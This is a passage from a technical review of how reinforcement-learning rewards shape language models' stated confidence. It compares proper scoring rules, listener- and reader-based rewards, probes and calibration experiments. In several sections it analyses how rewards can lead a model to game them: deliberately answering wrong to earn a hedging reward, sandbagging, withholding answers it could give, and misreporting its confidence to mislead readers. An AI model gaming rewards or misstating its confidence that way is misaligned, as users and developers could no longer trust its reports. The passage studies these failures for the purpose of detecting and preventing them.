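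Rubrics can also give credit for caveats. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in one of Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, 8.4% of the rubric weight went to criteria for safety statements, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. A stock disclaimer can satisfy these criteria, but putting one on every answer doesn't help readers identify the doubtful ones. However, about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and the main effect was longer answers with more claims, some of them false.

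This evidence is weaker than the evidence on confident wording. None of these experiments compares a model's caveats with its beliefs, so some of the added hedging may have been honest. The shorter answers leave information out, which overlaps with needless abstention but isn't the same as understating confidence.

Graders also disagree about what counts as overclaiming. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) trained a model to investigate case files and leave a case open when the evidence was insufficient. One judge rated 35% of the trained model's conclusions as overstated, while another rated only 11% that way. All the judges agreed that training had greatly reduced overstatement, so they were more reliable for comparing the model before and after training than for measuring how often it overstated. A reward based on the stricter judge would favour more caution than one based on the other.

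### Rewarding what the listener accepts

A developer can reward the effect of a response's wording on a listener instead of grading the wording itself. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had Mistral-7B write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy of the model acted as the listener. It saw each response with the answer blanked out, so it had to judge by the wording, and gave a probability of accepting the response. The researchers counted probabilities above the median, 0.66, as acceptance.

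In the ranking of the four possible results, a right answer that the listener accepts ties for first place with a wrong answer that the listener rejects. A right answer that the listener rejects comes next, and a wrong answer that the listener accepts comes last. The speaker was trained on pairs of responses to make the better-ranked one more likely.

To test whether this is proper, give the two top results a value of 1, the worst 0, and a rejected right answer $m$, somewhere between. For a speaker with belief $p$, confident wording that wins acceptance earns $p$ on average, and doubtful wording that leads to rejection earns $pm + (1-p)$. Confidence is better when

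$$p > \frac{1}{2-m}.$$

The ranking doesn't fix $m$, so this cutoff could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1 (about 0.67 if $m$ is one half). The reward therefore works like a single threshold on stated confidence, so the agent has no incentive to word a belief of 0.95 differently from one of 0.75 if both lead to acceptance.

Giving accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers the same top reward is a bigger problem, because it allows confidence reward hacking. A confident answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.7 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer in doubtful wording earns 1. Ranking accepted right answers above rejected wrong ones would give the speaker some reason to answer correctly.

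Stengel-Eskin and colleagues saw no clear sign of deliberate failure. In a study with human listeners, the original model answered 37 of 79 questions correctly and the trained model 37 of 78. Listeners accepted 32 of the original model's wrong answers but only 17 of the trained model's, and they accepted nearly as many right answers (30, down from 31). This is a substantial improvement, but only five people took part.

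Abstention rose from 0.8% to 25.3% on the main test set, compared with 8.9% after training on correctness alone. Much of this caution was sensible, because the original model was much less accurate on the questions where the trained model abstained. The training may also have been too limited to teach the model to fail on purpose, since it lasted at most 250 steps and used only responses the original model had already written.

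### Rewarding what the reader predicts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score a reader's forecast instead. Their model, Llama 2 7B, writes a paragraph on a topic, and a reader uses it to give probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer.

This reward is strictly proper for the reader's forecast. It also avoids the incentive to fail on purpose, even though it uses the same logarithmic score that made models give up when they rated their own answers. The right answer is fixed here before the model writes anything, so a paragraph of nonsense gets a low reward because the reader assigns little probability to that answer.

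The reward is improper for the probabilities the model literally states. Suppose a reader discounts each stated probability by moving it a fifth of the way towards 50%. A model with a belief of 80% then does best to write "87.5%", because the reader will conclude 80%. That report would mislead anyone who took it at face value, so the training works only to the extent that the model's later users interpret its reports as the reader in training did.

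Using human readers throughout training would be slow and expensive, so Band and colleagues trained a substitute. One model lists the answers that the paragraph suggests, and another gives each a probability. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so the writer could gain by getting the substitute to rate every answer as nearly certain. To prevent this, the reward subtracts $\lambda$ times the gap between the total and 1. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the honest forecast is the only best one. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, the writer would do best to double every probability, as long as none exceeded 1.

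The trained model gave readers better-calibrated forecasts than a version trained only to be factually correct, with equal or better accuracy. This held for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, it also held on science questions and biographies, neither of which the model had trained on. In the biographies, part of the gain in accuracy came from less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

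Readers also interpret the same words differently. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that the meaning of phrases such as "I think" depends heavily on context. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore represents each hedging phrase by a spread of perceived probabilities instead of a single number.

A reward based on readers' forecasts penalises wording that readers interpret differently. Under the Brier score, the average penalty rises by the variance of their interpretations. If readers take "probably" to mean 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, using the word adds 0.0225 to the penalty. Giving readers a number that is 15 points too high or too low adds the same amount if they take it literally. A model trained with many different readers would therefore have an incentive to replace "probably"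 with a number.

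## Checking whether a trained model misreports, and replacing the reward

Many of the rewards described so far would leave a finished model overconfident, but an overconfident model hasn't necessarily learned to misreport, because its belief may be wrong. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy has two parts:

$$\text{stated} - \text{accuracy} = (\text{stated} - \text{belief}) + (\text{belief} - \text{accuracy}).$$

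Only the first part is a misreport. To measure it, a developer needs to estimate the model's belief without relying on the model's own statement.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) makes such a comparison on MMLU-Pro, a ten-choice test on which the models were right 16–29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25–60 points above the average probability they gave to the tokens (pieces of text) for their chosen options. If those token probabilities were the models' beliefs, 25–60 points would be misreporting and the rest of the gap would be poor judgement. The worst cases were questions on which a model spread its probability over several options but still stated high confidence.

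### Estimating the belief

One way to estimate a model's belief is to ask it the same question many times. If it names the same film director in 70 of 100 attempts, its belief in that answer is perhaps 70%. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object that this share depends on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely outputs. With two possible answers, a share of 70% at temperature 1 becomes 84% at temperature 0.5 and 60% at temperature 2. Some sampling methods also discard unlikely tokens, which can make an uncertain model look certain. Keeling and Street suggest using temperature 1 and keeping every token, but add that nobody has explained why the resulting shares should match a belief.

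Training can also distort how often the model gives each answer, since a reward for correctness alone favours giving the most likely answer every time. Sampling from a copy saved before reinforcement learning avoids this, as long as the training hasn't changed what the model knows.

Token probabilities take less compute, since they need only one attempt. But *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that they are probabilities of the next token, not the strength of a belief in a claim. A model can affirm the same claim with "Yes", "yes" or "sure", so the developer has to add up the probabilities of these answers. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

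Token probabilities are especially misleading after a model has reasoned in writing. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92–100% of cases and usually gave it a probability close to 1. The final token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, not how likely the option is to be right. Sampling many lines of reasoning would capture more of the uncertainty.

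Stated confidence and token probabilities often disagree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them for 30 models on eight multiple-choice tasks. Across the questions within a task, the average correlation was only 0.135. Part of the reason is that many models state nearly the same confidence every time, which leaves little variation to track the token probabilities. Models tuned to follow instructions had a higher expected calibration error for stated confidence than untuned ones, 0.29 compared with 0.19. That might reflect what tuning rewards, but the two groups also received different prompts.

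A third method is to train a *probe*, a small predictor that takes the model's internal activations as input. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models with 7–8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, then trained probes to predict the share of right answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted stated confidence, and the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

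Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the stated-confidence direction moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%. Stated confidence can therefore change a lot while the questions stay the same.

The claim about accuracy is less secure. The probe learned from correctness labels, so it may use signs of a hard question that the model never uses as a measure of confidence. Nearly perpendicular directions are also weak evidence of separate signals, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations in the larger Gemma 3 27B, taken just before the answer, ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

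Probes can also fail on unfamiliar questions. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on trivia questions. Its ECE was 0.02 on those questions but 0.48 on CommonsenseQA. A developer who trusted that probe on CommonsenseQA would mistake the probe's errors for misreports by the model.

A developer can also look at the model's behavior, for example by letting it decline questions under a stated penalty for errors. In *Causal Evidence*, the model's internal confidence predicted when it abstained, and adding information about correctness did not improve the prediction. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) likewise traces stated confidence and later abstention to a shared internal state. But training can also distort abstention, and in earlier experiments many models barely responded to stated penalties.

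All these methods assume that the model has a belief. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model might instead produce different degrees of confidence in response to different prompts, without having a single underlying degree of belief. Miao and Ungar's results give this possibility some support. When a model only rated its confidence, the direction for high confidence partly aligned with the direction for high accuracy (a cosine of 0.26). When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the two directions were largely opposite (−0.63).

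A developer can run a useful check without settling the philosophical question. If repeated sampling, token probabilities and a probe agree across several wordings, and all differ from the stated confidence, misreporting is a reasonable diagnosis. If the three measures disagree with one another, the developer can record that the model has no stable belief about the question, as Ren and colleagues do when a model gives inconsistent answers about a fact. The check needs a fair number of questions, because even with 400 answers and a true success rate of 80%, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about two percentage points.

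### What FermiEval can and can't show

Epstein and colleagues found on the 2025 test FermiEval that "99%" intervals contained the truth only about 65% of the time. They also made this kind of comparison for intervals. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals beside those they built from its token probabilities.

| Requested level | Coverage, stated intervals | Coverage, token probabilities | Winkler score, stated | Winkler score, token probabilities |
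|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The stated intervals covered about the same share of answers whatever confidence level the researchers requested. The token probabilities gave coverage much closer to the requested level, so the model seems to have had information about its uncertainty that its stated intervals did not reflect. The token probabilities also gave better (lower) Winkler scores at the 95% and 99% levels, but not at 90%.

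The two methods also used different prompts. The model could reason briefly before stating an interval, but it had to give a single integer when its token probabilities were measured. Epstein and colleagues argue that reasoning narrows a model's uncertainty because the model commits to one line of thought. The model may therefore have had a narrower belief when it stated its interval, and reported that belief honestly.

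Even a clear reporting gap wouldn't show that a reward caused it, because the researchers didn't vary how any model was trained. They propose a different explanation, the *perception tunnel*. In each attempt, the model considers only a random slice of its full belief, containing a share $\beta$ of the probability, and reports an honest interval for that slice. A 90% interval then covers $0.9\beta$ on average, and a 99% interval covers $0.99\beta$. With $\beta = 0.65$, these are 59% and 64%, close to the coverage in the table.

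A developer can test this explanation by asking the model for its interval many times, then taking the 5% quantile of all the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of all the upper bounds. If the explanation is right, this recovers the full 90% interval. Epstein and colleagues prove that it works under their assumptions, but report no experiment. If a reward had instead taught the model to give the same narrow interval every time, combining its answers would barely widen the interval.

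When a model's beliefs vary between attempts, it is unclear which interval would be honest. Epstein and colleagues want the model to report the average of its beliefs over all attempts, because otherwise any narrow interval could count as an honest report of what it believed on that attempt.

A developer who only needs better coverage can skip the diagnosis. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the truth fell outside the intervals on a separate set of questions, then adjusted all later intervals by a fixed amount. For GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the Winkler score to 20.8, 42.7 and 109.0 at the three levels, better than the scores in either column of the table. But the adjustment is the same for every question, so it doesn't help a reader identify the hard ones.

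### Changing only the reward

To find out whether a reward causes misreporting, a developer can train copies of the same model with different rewards and keep everything else the same, including the questions, prompt, algorithm and number of training steps. Tan and colleagues compared confidence rewards this way, and Bereket and Leskovec used the same approach to compare training algorithms.

The test is more convincing if the developer predicts the misreports beforehand. For example, the developer could train three copies with penalties equal to the gap between report and outcome raised to the powers 1.5, 2 and 3. At a belief of 80%, the reports with the lowest expected penalty, as calculated earlier, are 94%, 80% and 67%. If the copies move towards those reports, poor judgement is an unlikely explanation, since all three learned from the same questions. Repeating the training several times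 with each penalty would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

Questions with known probabilities make the result easier to interpret. In Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic task, for instance, the right confidence was known without a probe. But a reward might affect reports about real questions differently.

Yaldiz and colleagues offer an alternative to the explanation that rewards cause overconfidence. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to answer commonsense questions and to judge whether content was safe, and used the probability of the final decision token as the model's confidence. Before training, they sampled 64 responses to each question, and the models gave the decision token a probability above 0.99 in 95% to 99.9% of the responses.

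If almost every response ends with near-certainty, there are hardly any moderately confident responses for reinforcement learning to make more common. So on this account, a better reward for whole responses wouldn't help.

The experiment doesn't distinguish this account from the ordinary one, because it rewarded only correctness. That reward wouldn't favour moderate confidence even if the model sometimes produced it. To tell the two accounts apart, a developer would have to add a proper score for the decision token's probability to the reward for the whole response. If calibration still failed to improve, the lack of suitable responses would be the better explanation.

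Yaldiz and colleagues instead adjusted the decision token's probability directly. They pushed it towards 1 after a right answer, and pushed the probabilities of all the options towards equality after a wrong one. On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model's ECE was 0.16 after this training and 0.24 after ordinary reinforcement learning, with 74% accuracy in both cases. Supervised training on the right answers gave a lower ECE of 0.07, but accuracy was only 69%.

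This adjustment isn't a proper score in general. Suppose the model draws its decision from the probabilities that the training adjusts. With two options, the pushes balance when the probability equals the belief. With five options, if the model has a belief of 0.7 in one and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the pushes balance when the favored option's probability is about 0.44. A longer run or a heavier weight could therefore teach the model to hedge.

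### Patterns in the reports

Without a controlled comparison, the shape of the reports can still suggest which reward to suspect.

| Pattern | Reward that could produce it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all reports at 0% or 100% | Absolute error, or a proper score with GRPO's division | The model can check its answers |
| One high value for everything | Correctness alone, or a grader that prefers confident wording | A habit from before the training |
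| One middling value for everything | Calibration error over a batch | The model can't tell easy questions from hard ones |
| Narrower intervals on harder questions | A point for a hit minus a price for width | The model misjudges which questions are hard |
| "Unknown" with confidence 0 | A confidence penalty too heavy for the correctness bonus | The question has no available answer |

A pattern in a model's stated confidence is weak evidence that the reward caused it, because other causes are common. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3–9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. A developer who finds a model stating one high value after training should therefore check whether it did so before training.

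For reports at the extremes, the developer can check how often the answers reported at 100% are right. If 99% of them are right, the model may be reliably identifying correct answers. Rounding up to 100% is a more likely explanation if only 75% are right and repeated sampling produces different answers to many of the same questions. For intervals, the developer can sort the questions by how much the model's point estimates vary between attempts. Honestly reported intervals should generally be wider where the estimates vary more.

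When a model answers "unknown", the developer can ask again and require a best guess. If many of the guesses are right, the model was withholding answers it could have given. If few are right, that is evidence that the abstentions were honest, though a model that has learned to fail on purpose might also guess badly. The developer should therefore compare the model's guesses with those of a copy trained on correctness alone.

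Missing reports can hide any of these patterns. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, some prompt wordings often produced no readable confidence. A calibration figure averaged over wordings could omit 20–25% of the outputs without showing that they were missing. The developer should count unreadable reports separately for each prompt and question set.

### Choosing a replacement

Before picking a reward formula, the developer has to decide what the model should report. If a service withholds answers below one fixed level of confidence, the model only needs to answer or abstain. If users face different stakes, they need a probability. The developer can ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles when the answer is a quantity, and a probability for each answer when a question has several plausible ones.

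The next step is to pick a proper score for that report. If one reward covers both the answer and the confidence, a correctness bonus minus the squared error is a safe starting point, as long as the weight on the error is at most 1. The logarithmic score suits training where the answer stays fixed. For quantiles, the score to use is the pinball loss, or the Winkler score for a pair of them.

The developer should then compute the best-paying report for a range of beliefs, using the reward exactly as the training code will apply it, with every cap, bonus and rounding rule. This takes a few lines of Python:

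```
import numpy as np

reports = np.arange(101) / 100

def right(q): return 1 - (1 - q)**2
def wrong(q): return -q**2

for p in np.arange(0, 101, 5) / 100:
    average = p * right(reports) + (1 - p) * wrong(reports)
    print(p, reports[average.argmax()], average.max())
```

The second column should match the first. The third column, the reward for honest reporting, should never fall as the belief rises. If it does, the model may gain by answering badly on purpose.

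The calculation can reveal problems even in a reward named after a proper score. Suppose a model states a whole number from 0 to 10, and the code treats "10" as 99.9% to keep the logarithmic score finite. For a belief of 97%, the best report is "9", and "10" is best only above about 98%.

A grid can't reveal distortions from the training algorithm, so the developer also has to check how the algorithm turns rewards into updates, especially whether it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. After training, the developer needs to test the new model on kinds of questions it hasn't trained on. The test should measure accuracy, calibration, and how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones.

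### Training only the confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the logarithmic score as the reward. The model first answered a trivia question, then stated its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. The reward affected only the second step, so the model couldn't raise its score by giving a bad answer.

The table compares the model before and after training on TriviaQA, including how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones (AUROC).

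| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%. A model could reduce its ECE simply by lowering every stated confidence, but the gain in AUROC shows that this one also got better at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the ranking improved but the calibration didn't.

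Measuring how often the untrained model's answers agreed across repeated samples gave an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA. Much of the information about which answers were likely to be correct was therefore available before training, which suggests that the untrained model's stated confidence left it out. Training made this information available in a single response, but it also gave the model feedback on its mistakes, so better judgement may account for some of the gain.

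The method also worked on other models, though less completely. ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.53 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.32 to 0.09 for Gemma-2-9B. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters. They counted a trivia answer as right if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer, so the models were trained to report the probability of passing that check.

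### Scoring every number the model could state

*ConfTuner* uses fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and the method reads the probability $w_i$ that it would state each whole-number percentage $i$. The loss is the average squared error over all 101 possibilities:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(a-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every example adjusts the probabilities of all the numbers, including those that the model would rarely state. This should reduce the problem that Yaldiz and colleagues describe, because training doesn't have to wait for the model to produce a suitable number by chance.

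The researchers trained three models with 7–8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them there and on four other sets.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before | After | Average ECE on four other sets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The same proper score worked very well for Llama but left Qwen badly miscalibrated, even on the kind of question it had trained on. Transfer was also uneven across datasets, which the averages don't show. Llama's ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.04 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.15 to 0.14 on StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps. On GSM8K, Qwen's ECE stayed at 0.13.

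### Training on several candidate answers

A single confidence doesn't show which other answers might be right. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Qwen3-8B learned to give three different answers, each with its own confidence. It earned a point for each right answer and lost the average squared error of the three confidences. Averaging gives each answer's error one third the weight of its bonus, which is below the limit of 1, so the model still earns more by giving a better answer than by deliberately giving a wrong one.

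The table gives the ECE for the first answer, which the model usually treats as the likeliest.

| Test | One answer, correctness only | One answer, with squared error | Three answers, correctness only | Three answers, with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with evidence removed | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

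On medical diagnosis, the three-answer model was very well calibrated. Its first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the one-answer model trained with squared error, but it found more of the plausible diagnoses. On programming tasks, first-answer accuracy rose from 27% to 48%.

In the HotpotQA experiment, the model misreported its confidence even though the reward did not favour doing so. Only one answer to each question could be right, and fewer than 30% of the model's sets contained it. Honest confidences would therefore have summed to less than 0.3 on average, but the model's tended to sum to 1. The researchers attribute this to a strong habit from before the training. Lower totals would have earned more reward, but the model didn't explore enough to learn this. Because the reward favoured honesty, this result fits the explanation from Yaldiz and colleagues better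 than their own experiment does.

### When a proper reward isn't enough

Proper rewards can also work less well when other researchers test them. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used RLCR, the correctness-plus-Brier reward, to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. The model's ECE was 0.07 on MATH-500 but 0.32 on the harder 2025 AIME. Outside mathematics, it was 0.22 on programming, 0.40 on logic and 0.52 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nearly all of this error was overconfidence. Raising the weight on the Brier term traded accuracy for calibration rather than consistently improving both.

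The algorithm may partly explain these results. Wang and colleagues describe a version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, a step Damani and colleagues left out of the original RLCR experiments. If the replication kept this step, the model trained on a distorted version of the proper reward. A developer who gets similar results should remove the division before concluding that the Brier score doesn't work.

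The paper's own method, RLCM, takes the confidence from a probe instead of the model's words. It cuts each line of reasoning at several points and estimates how often the model would succeed from there. The reward includes the probe's average confidence at promising points minus its average confidence at unpromising ones. This difference is linear in the confidences, so a model that stated its own numbers would score best by saying 100% or 0%. In RLCM, the probe supplies the numbers and is trained separately, with a proper logarithmic loss.

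RLCM had an ECE of 0.04 on GPQA. But a probe on a model trained for correctness alone did almost as well, at 0.05, so the new reward explains little of RLCM's advantage over RLCR on that test. The reward may have helped more on programming, where the ECE was 0.05 with RLCM and 0.13 with the probe on the correctness-only model.

These results favour probes, while those of Bani-Harouni and colleagues favour stated confidence on unfamiliar questions. The choice also depends on who will use the number. A probe needs access to the model's activations and can guide software that decides when to trust an answer, but it doesn't change the confidence stated in the answer itself. For example, a probe could give the developer a better estimate of 50% while the model still writes "I'm 95% sure" to the reader.
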